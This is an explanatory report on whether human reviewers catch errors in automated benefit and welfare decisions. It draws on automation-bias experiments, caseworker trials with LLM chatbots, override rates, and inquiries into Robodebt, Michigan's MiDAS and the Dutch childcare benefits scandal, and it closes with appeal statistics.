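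Researchers in the Netherlands ran three experiments to test for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer because it is a computer. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The prediction did not sway participants more when they were told it came from an algorithm, either in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

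This finding shows only that people do not defer to computers more than to experts. They still follow bad advice from both.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

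Dutch police officers behaved similarly when researchers gave them a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. *'Just like I thought'* reported in 2023 that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and that adding explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer like this will reject some bad advice, as a reviewer should. But if the official reading Dana's file already thinks part-time workers hide their earnings, she will find the old wage record convincing, though she might have questioned the same record in the file of someone she trusted more.

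People also reject correct advice. In an experiment unrelated to welfare, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but the cadets were not noticeably better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

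According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A figure measured in one job therefore does not carry over to another, and an agency has to observe its own staff at work to know how they behave.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

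A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study whether human reviewers catch automated errors. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

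The fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, for instance by reading a zero where the county's database held a record. Some of the scores staff saw were therefore too high and others too low, though most were close to the right figure. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

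Staff used the tool. They still investigated about 45 percent of calls, but chose more of the high-scoring ones and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They also noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been right, since the social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others.

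Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference suggests that they spotted and set aside some of the false alarms, even though this required a supervisor's approval. A false alarm is the kind of mistake that harms a claimant with a high fraud score. What the caller said may have justified investigating some of the wrongly labelled calls, since even a corrected score is only a prediction.

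De-Arteaga and her colleagues thought several features of the job had helped. Staff heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, where the information the program had misread was often still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so people hired later might rely on it more. The researchers could not test these explanations because they were studying past events.

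The study is evidence against the claim that people inevitably defer to machines. It is also consistent with Green's proposal that agencies find out whether oversight works in a particular setting, since oversight partly worked in this one.

### Benefit caseworkers and chatbots

More recent experiments use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP and other benefits. These caseworkers don't decide claims, so the results apply directly to community helpers and only by analogy to officials.

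Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid rules, covering mistakes that auditors often find in real cases. One group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that each of the 94 saw suggestions that were right between 53 and 100 percent of the time.

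Caseworkers on their own got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with suggestions averaged 70 percent, and those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, reached 76 percent. The averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some people:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | How often the chatbot must be right to help |
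|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowers caseworkers' accuracy by about 45 percentage points and a correct one raises it by about 10, so the chatbot has to be right more than about 81 percent of the time before caseworkers are better off with it. That figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Wrong suggestions do less harm on hard questions, which caseworkers often get wrong anyway. A tool can therefore raise the average score while leading people into mistakes on questions they would have answered correctly alone, and an agency that measures only the average won't notice those mistakes.

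The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and years of experience made little difference to their scores. They also rejected a lot of correct advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

Caseworkers might do better on real cases, where they can look up a rule and a family depends on the answer, or they might do worse. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, was right 85 percent of the time on the multiple-choice questions but 76 percent of the time on a sample where it had to write its own answer. About 37 percent of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers are often distracted at work too. In a 14-week trial of the chatbot under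 normal working conditions, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a similar weakness among 61 community health workers in India, who were given advice on situations they meet in their work. On the less ambiguous questions, they followed 84.7 percent of the correct answers and 58.7 percent of the incorrect ones. They could tell correct from incorrect advice to some extent, but still accepted most of the incorrect advice.

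In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller trial with officials who do decide claims, eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment agency. When a worker has quit, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker or the employer for more details before deciding whether the worker qualifies. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Each adjudicator worked on old claims, with the tool one week and without it the next, and colleagues from the agency's quality team compared the results without knowing which had been produced with the tool.

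All eight adjudicators said the tool was useful. It saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the quality team had no clear preference for the questions written with its help. The two adjudicators who said it often gave them new ideas wrote better questions with it and caught up with their colleagues. This is promising for consistency, but the evidence comes from only two people.

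The Colorado trial measured the questions, not the final decisions, so it cannot show whether anyone would have caught a wrong denial. It does show that an agency shouldn't rely on staff opinions to judge how well a tool works.

### How often staff overrule the software

The override rate, the share of results that staff change, is the simplest thing to count in an office already using the software. Poland's job centres had one of the lowest recorded rates. From 2014 until the government abandoned the system in 2019, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. It used their records and an interview in which even a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. About 2 percent of people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.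 The third profile excluded people from most programmes, and they could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

At Polish job centres, the clerk who did the interview could reject the computer's result. Early statistics showed clerks rejecting just under 1 result in 100, the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch reported in *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the change. The labour ministry had presented the tool as advice, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and frequent overruling would have defeated that aim.

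Many of Poland's clerks were critical of the software, so it is hard to believe that they rarely overrode it because it was nearly always right. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to explain why clerks so rarely corrected the system, and found that some worked around it without openly overruling it. If a clerk picks another of the 22 answers to get the profile she thinks is right, the statistics count her as agreeing with the computer. Clerks may therefore have used more judgment than the override figure shows, but nobody could review what they did or learn from it.

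A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. An official who overrules 50 decisions, 40 of them wrong, has the same 5 percent override rate as one who overrules 50 at random and catches two or three mistakes. A very low rate does limit how many mistakes officials can have corrected. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong and officials change only 1 percent, they have corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes.

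*How context matters* (2025) argues that earlier research on oversight focused too much on people's mental limitations. In the Polish case, policy, working conditions, professional standards and the technology itself all affected what staff did. This helps explain the gap between Poland and Allegheny County, where staff did not investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory. Allegheny staff could also check the county's records, which gave them a more reliable way to disagree.

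### When software chooses which claims to check

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that look likely to be fraudulent, and staff then examine them. The department says that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

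Even when people make the final decisions, the software can still make the important choice of whose claim gets examined. The department's fairness analysis of February 2024 found statistically significant differences in how the model treated different groups. The department still considered the system reasonable and proportionate, partly because people made the final decisions.

Human review can prevent wrongful refusals, but it cannot undo the delay and extra paperwork for honest claimants whom a model selects for checks. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants and 20 fraudulent claims. The model selects 100 claims from the first group and 50 from the second, and 15 of the selected claims in each group are fraudulent. Even if staff judge every selected file correctly, 85 honest people in the first group have had to wait and send more documents, compared with 35 in the second. Reviewers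 cannot see this difference from the files they check, because each file they clear looks like a case of the system working.

Staff also know that the files they receive have been flagged, and may read them more suspiciously as a result. The department, or any agency with a similar model, could measure this by mixing in claims chosen at random without telling staff which were which. If staff refused a much smaller share of identical claims when they came without a flag, the flag would be influencing the decision. Random claims would also show how much fraud the model misses. But more honest claimants would face a check, so the random sample should be small.

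There is a good case for selecting claims this way, since random checks would inconvenience more honest people for each fraud found. But a human decides only at the last step, and the fairness of the selection has to be checked across all claims.

### What a reviewer needs

An official who has only a few seconds to clear a file cannot phone Dana about her old job. The Colorado trial gives some indication of how much more time helps. The quality team compared questions that adjudicators wrote during the trial without the tool with those the agency had actually sent. The team preferred the trial versions 56 percent of the time and the originals 26 percent. Extra time may not explain all of the improvement, because the adjudicators in the trial also had no backlog and saw the relevant information on one screen. They may also have been more skilled than average, or have tried harder because researchers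 were watching.

Access to the file matters because a reviewer who sees only the software's summary will take its mistakes as facts. Allegheny's staff could compare the score with the call and the original records. In Dana's case, the official would need the date of the wage return, any payslips she has sent and a way to reach her.

Explaining the software's recommendations to reviewers often failed to help and sometimes made people trust the software more. Explanations are probably more useful when the reviewer can check them, just as Dana can answer a letter that names the wages counted against her. For the same reason, Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word, and they are studying whether this improves accuracy. Green points to another promising method, which is to have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before she sees the software's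 recommendation. This takes longer, but she has to look at the evidence first.

In Allegheny County, staff needed approval to disregard a mandatory label but not to follow it. A benefits agency would similarly push staff towards stopping payments if they needed a supervisor's signature to keep paying a flagged claimant but not to stop. Requiring approval might prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, and Green lists it among the measures that researchers should test. An agency that adopts this requirement could at least require the same approval to stop payments as to continue them.

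Officials also need to be able to overrule the system without fear of blame. As Poland's clerks understood, an official who follows a wrong flag can say she relied on the system, but if she overrules a correct one, the mistake is her own. Managers make this worse when they review only overrides, because they miss the wrong flags that staff accepted. Reviewing a sample of both overrides and accepted flags would be fairer to staff and reveal more errors.

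An agency can test whether its reviewers catch automated errors by adding files with known mistakes to their queue and counting how many they find. It should add correct files too, so that reviewers can't score well just by overruling everything. The test files should arrive at the normal pace and look like the others, and no real claimant's payment should depend on them.

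## Official inquiries into automated benefit systems that failed

Governments usually order an inquiry after a disaster. The reports can explain in detail how safeguards failed, but not how often they fail, because errors that officials correct quickly don't lead to inquiries. Three failures are especially well documented: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In all three, claimants objected early, but the agencies kept making the same mistakes.

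### Turning an average into a debt

Most Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what the claimant earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, found far more mismatches between claimants' reported earnings and the tax office's figures than its staff could examine. It counted 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, and staff had checked about 20,000 files for each year. Mismatches were a reasonable way to choose which files to check, since some of these people had under-reported their wages, but from 2015 the department let software turn mismatches into debts.

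As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a café worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. Her employer reports A$13,000 to the tax office, and the software calculates

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500.

She now appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job and truthfully reported no income. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10 percent penalty.

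Averaging is accurate only for someone whose income hardly changes, which is unusual among people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed government data for the inquiry, told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that he had warned about the method in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that". Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit eventually ended the scheme, received a demand for A$2,754, but the debt was only A$1.48 when the department recalculated it from her actual fortnightly pay.

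### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) compared the new process with what staff had done before. According to passages from its report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers previously contacted the claimant, read her file and, if necessary, used their legal powers to get information from her employer. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant had agreed that the result matched what she earned.

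Under Robodebt, the claimant had to go online and explain the mismatch herself. If she did not reply, or could not explain it to the department's satisfaction, the software averaged her income and raised a debt against her. The department's promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process as far as possible.

This put the burden of proof on the claimant. She might need five-year-old payslips from a café that had since closed, though nobody had told her to keep them. The department could demand wage records from employers, but it left the search to her, though she had less power to make them answer. If she failed, the department could deduct the debt from her current benefit, send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

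The department had evidence of the problem before it expanded the scheme. The Commission concluded from the results of a pilot that about 60 percent of the planned cases would probably produce inaccurate debts because they relied on averaging. In January 2017, a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. She also said staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence a claimant or employer had already provided. Within 15 minutes, Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, dictated a reply that did not address the incorrect debts.

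If the employee was right, some staff had a claimant's payslips but could not use them, so their involvement did not amount to human review.

### Why about 210 tribunal rulings did not stop it

Claimants could appeal, and some who did won. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against the method as a tribunal member in 2017, has since studied how the appeals failed to stop it. His involvement gives him a personal stake in the findings, though the Royal Commission reached similar conclusions. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Only about 400 of those debts, or roughly one in 2,000, reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard independent appeals.

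A claimant first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, although no law required this, and then go through an internal review. Officials also avoided or delayed making the formal decision she needed to appeal to the tribunal. Internal reviewers could not easily notice the underlying mistake. Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes printouts of debt calculations full of acronyms, which busy reviewers had little time to work out. They often checked for basic errors instead, such as a mistake in recording that someone had a partner.

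The tribunal's members had the expertise to work through these printouts. In about 210 cases, they ruled the method unlawful. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averages for everyone else.

The department could do this because it never appealed its tribunal losses. The tribunal's first tier heard benefit cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal to the second tier would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling, which the department might have had to apply to the whole scheme. Carney and the Royal Commission both concluded that officials had deliberately avoided this. The Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy,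 who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme.

Losing these cases in private had very little effect on the department. If each of the 210 rulings cancelled one debt, the tribunal corrected about one debt in 3,800. The software could raise 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated in a year. In the 49 days the department allows itself for an internal review, the software could have raised another 140,000.

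The appeals were difficult to count because the department had not marked which cases came from Robodebt. For the Royal Commission, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many claimants lost or gave up at that stage. New Zealand's ministry had a similar gap in its records when it tried to count wrongful suspensions.

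### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine Robodebt as a whole rather than one debt at a time. After public criticism at the end of 2016, the department paused the scheme and the Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed it.

Officials had concealed what they knew. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that using averages in this way might not be consistent with social security law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. In 2017, officials falsely told the Ombudsman that they had adjusted the scheme to address the earlier legal concerns.

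In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

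Deception is only part of the explanation. The Ombudsman's office had strong powers that it did not use, and Carney reports that the office left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its published findings. When it raised the issue again in 2018, it accepted the department's assurances. According to the Commission, the suicides of some people with alleged debts did not prompt either department to examine the problem across the scheme.

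### The court case and compensation

Legal aid lawyers brought the question before the Federal Court in 2019. The government dropped the debt of their first client, Madeleine Masterton, after she sued, which threatened to end her case without a ruling. It also dropped the debt of another client, Amato, but it had taken her tax refund, and her claim for interest on that money helped keep the case going. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November, the government consented to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid.

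The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action was first settled for A$112 million in compensation. That settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later discovered, and lawyers reopened the case. On June 23, 2026, the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each, up to eleven years after the first debts.

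The payment could have reduced people's benefits if the department had counted it as income. The government proposed a law to exempt it from tax and income tests, AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the law in September 2026, according to OPAX's legislation-tracking page *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action was still fighting over its own share.

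### Could it happen again in Australia?

Several reforms address what went wrong. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It can publish anonymous versions of important rulings even if the government does not appeal. Its president can refer a recurring problem to ministers, agencies and a revived Administrative Review Council, and the agency then has three months to report what it has done. A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

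Carney thinks these changes give people better ways to correct their own cases but still do too little for others affected by the same mistake. The tribunal quickly found its first recurring problem, which was that the agency's computers had misallocated earnings that overlapped two benefit fortnights. This caused at least 100,000 wrong payments, some too high and some too low. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. By the end of July 2025, the tribunal had published 104 of its benefit rulings, although it had finished more than 4,300 benefit cases in its first eight and a half months. Its second-tier benefit hearings are no longer public, so outsiders now depend on the tribunal to publish the important rulings.

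A later failure gives some support to Carney's doubts. In April 2022, Parliament changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who had missed certain requirements, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. After the employment department realised this, it took ten months to pause the cancellations. It has since promised to involve a public servant in every decision to impose a penalty.

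The courts stopped Robodebt because averaging broke the law. Carney also points out that if Parliament had amended the law to allow averaging, Amato would have lost her main argument, and the calculation would still have attributed wages to people in fortnights when they earned nothing. He therefore wants a regulator that looks for harmful automated decisions without waiting for complaints, and can order agencies to change them. The Royal Commission had already recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government held a consultation in 2024, then did little until July 2026, when it promised to develop a framework, but no such regulator exists yet.

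Officials could mislead a new regulator just as they misled the Ombudsman. The regulator would be harder to mislead if it could run the software on real cases itself instead of relying on the agency's description. Carney is sceptical of consultation and pilots before a launch, because a government that has already counted on the savings will not want to hear bad news. But Robodebt's pilot did find the flaw. If the department had been required to publish the results, as under Ben Green's proposal for public scrutiny before an agency adopts software, it would have had to defend a 60 percent figure in public.

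### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, could spread earnings evenly over a period, in its case the weeks of a quarter. If someone earned $5,200 in the first few weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, the software could record $400 for each of the 13 weeks, making her truthful claim for the later weeks look false. Robodebt would have calculated a debt from such a discrepancy, while MiDAS could also classify her claim as fraudulent.

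In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the system worked, based on the claimants' allegations. The system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to answer. The questionnaire often went to their online unemployment accounts, which they had little reason to open if they had found work and stopped claiming. Some paper notices went to old addresses. If a claimant did not reply, the software could make a finding of fraud without anyone examining the evidence.

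Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the finding against them only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a mistaken finding of a $1,500 overpayment could leave a claimant owing $7,500 plus interest. Australia's 10 percent penalty on the same amount would have been $150.

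The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and, under pressure from a federal lawsuit, went back over its past cases. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
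| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

This is the closest any of the three cases comes to directly comparing automated decisions with decisions involving staff. The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, but their involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received the ones with stronger evidence. It is also unclear how much these employees did, since "some human involvement" could mean a phone call to the employer or a few clicks.

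Even when an employee was involved, nearly half of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong. If the agency had responded to criticism only by assigning an employee to every case, it could have gone on accusing thousands of innocent people.

Stopping the software took less than two years, but compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, sued in 2015. An appeals court counted the time limit from the notices of fraud and ruled that he and the other claimants had acted too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the time limit ran from when the state took their money. In 2022, it ruled by four votes to three that they could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to the $20 million settlement that October. It had already refunded a similar amount to people it had wrongly accused.

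An agency had accused people through notices that many never saw. Those notices caused a second problem in the argument over time limits, when people nearly lost their right to compensation because they had not responded quickly enough.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, usually in advance, and can reclaim it if they were not entitled to it. From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why the model had chosen an application. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as a factor in selecting applications.

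Some of the people who suffered were not selected by software. Fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used them. The National Ombudsman later criticised the tax authority for treating 232 families harshly in one such case, which began in 2014. Their agency was under suspicion, but the authority had not established that each family had done anything wrong.

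Parents under investigation faced an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, with the state paying €9,000 in advance and the parent owing €3,000. If she could prove payment of only €2,500, the authority could demand back the whole €9,000. A missing signature or receipt could have the same effect. Many parents who could not repay were also unable to get an ordinary payment plan, because officials had labelled them as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

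An official might have looked at this parent's file, confirmed that €500 was missing and correctly applied the authority's rule. Checking the facts more carefully would not have helped her, because she needed someone with the power to reduce the demand to a reasonable amount, and neither the officials nor the courts thought they had that power.

Parents could appeal, first to the tax authority and then to a court. For years, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed with the authority that the law required full repayment, and lower courts generally followed it. The parliamentary inquiry into the scandal found that the tax authority had failed to give judges all the relevant documents. In October 2019, the Council changed its position and ruled that the authority could take the size of the mistake into account, although the legislation had not changed. The Council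 later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

In March 2017, the tax authority's own lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly towards the parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. Managers did not act on her memo, which became public only in 2020. The inquiry's report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

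Redress has been slow partly because officials are again examining files one at a time. The government offered a flat payment of €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, so that parents would not first have to prove all their losses. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on further losses, such as a home or a business. A flat payment gives some people too much and others far too little, but it reaches them sooner than a full calculation, which again requires parents to find old records.

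### Where people were involved and where they were not

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review before the adverse decision | Removed from most cases | Absent from about 40,000 fraud findings; some human involvement in about 22,600 | Officials examined many files but applied a rule with no room for small mistakes |
| What could count against an innocent claimant | Having no old payslips | Not answering a notice | A small missing payment or document |
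| Independent appeal | Often worked, but only for the person who appealed | Many people missed the deadline | Courts upheld the rule until 2019 |
| How long the practice lasted | 2015 to 2019 | 2013 to 2015 | Years, until 2019 |

Having a competent official check each case before the decision would probably have helped most in Australia. The previous system had such officials, and anyone who compared the averages with a claimant's payslips could see the error. In Michigan, the benefit would have depended on whether the employee investigated the accusation or merely processed it. In the Netherlands, officials and judges could not have done much unless they had understood the law differently.

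Robodebt also treated a missing explanation as grounds for using the average, and MiDAS treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Neither system distinguished people who had moved house from people with something to hide. An agency can reduce this danger at little expense by trying a second way of contacting someone before it acts. Phone calls would have revealed that some of the accused had never seen the letter, although they would not have fixed averaging.

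Carney argues that people should not have an individual right of appeal against a risk-scoring tool that only picks cases for investigation, because human investigators also have to choose where to start. He would have regulators check such tools for bias instead. This makes sense if an investigation does little harm to an innocent person. In the Netherlands, an investigation could lead to a demand to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so being selected mattered a great deal even though the model did not decide anything.

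Politics helps to explain why agencies resisted correction for so long. Robodebt's officials were trying to deliver savings that the government had already announced. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the evidence at the inquiry was that welfare fraud was tiny, but ministers had given a different impression over the years. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks after a fraud in 2013 in which gangs used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits. Both governments had a legitimate interest in stopping improper payments, but the political pressure to do so made it harder for officials to admit that they were also taking money from people who had done nothing wrong.

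*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found similar resistance in 43 disputes over AI systems in fields such as health, education and policing. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny or made limited concessions that gained them time. The researchers chose prominent, well-documented disputes, so their study, like the inquiries, cannot show how common such resistance is.

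Staff at Sweden's student-aid programme also dealt with differences in people's yearly income, but according to Carney's 2023 chapter, they explained the figures to students and gave them an immediate chance to correct any errors.

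## Appeal statistics and what they show

Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached Australia's appeal tribunal. People challenge ordinary benefit decisions more often, and the UK and the US both publish figures on the outcomes. The most detailed figures cover disability benefits, where officials usually weigh the medical evidence themselves, so they show how appeals work in general rather than how well appeals correct errors made by software.

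### From refusal to tribunal in the UK

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability. If the Department for Work and Pensions refuses a claim, the claimant has one month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which a different official at the department reviews the decision. The department can accept a request up to 12 months late if she has a good reason. If the reconsideration goes against her, she has another month to appeal to an independent tribunal, which can also accept late appeals.

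In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, worked out how many people get through each stage. In 2025–26, just over 30 percent of applicants who received a PIP decision asked for a reconsideration, some because they wanted a higher award. The department turned down 74 percent of these requests. Of the people it turned down, 44 percent appealed, and 65 percent of appeals succeeded.

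Of every 100 people who asked for a reconsideration, about 26 had their decision changed at that stage. Of the other 74, about 33 appealed, of whom 21 won, and 41 gave up after the second refusal. These figures are approximate because the percentages behind them describe one year's cases rather than one group of people. Six years earlier, applicants were more likely to ask for a reconsideration, to win it, to appeal if they lost and to win the appeal.

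A PIP reconsideration, the first stage, took an average of 43 days in the latest quarter, 36 days less than a year before, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*. The tribunal has become slower. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that benefit appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks. Someone who needs both stages waits about ten months, not counting time spent preparing the case.

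The tribunal received 46,000 benefit appeals in those three months, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and finished 31,000. By the end of June it had about 129,000 open cases, although the statisticians suspect this figure is some 5,000 too high. It overturned the department's decision in 60 percent of the cases it decided at a hearing. The rate was 67 percent for PIP and 45 percent for Universal Credit.

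### Four stages in the United States

State agencies make the first decision on disability claims for the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays the benefits. This decision takes about six and a half months. A claimant who is refused then has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by a different examiner and medical team. That takes about six more months, according to a guide to appeals from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. If she loses again, she has another 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the SSA but decides the case afresh.

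Someone who loses at the hearing can ask the SSA's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision, and can then sue in federal court, again with 60 days for each step. The Council and the court mainly look for mistakes in how the judge handled the case. Winning at either stage usually leads to another hearing rather than an award of benefits.

Claimants win 16 percent of reconsiderations and 50 percent of hearings, according to Empire Justice Center's *New Bill Would Make Reconsideration Optional*. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard*, a company's compilation of official data, gives a higher rate for hearings of 57.6 percent in the year to July 2026, based on 204,649 awards in 355,317 decisions by judges. Much of the difference seems to come from what each figure counts. Awards were 48 percent of all 426,563 cases that hearing offices closed.

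The other 71,000 or so cases closed without a decision for or against the claimant. Judges can dismiss an appeal because the claimant filed it late or missed the hearing, and SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) counts such claims as denied. A success rate based only on decisions leaves these claimants out.

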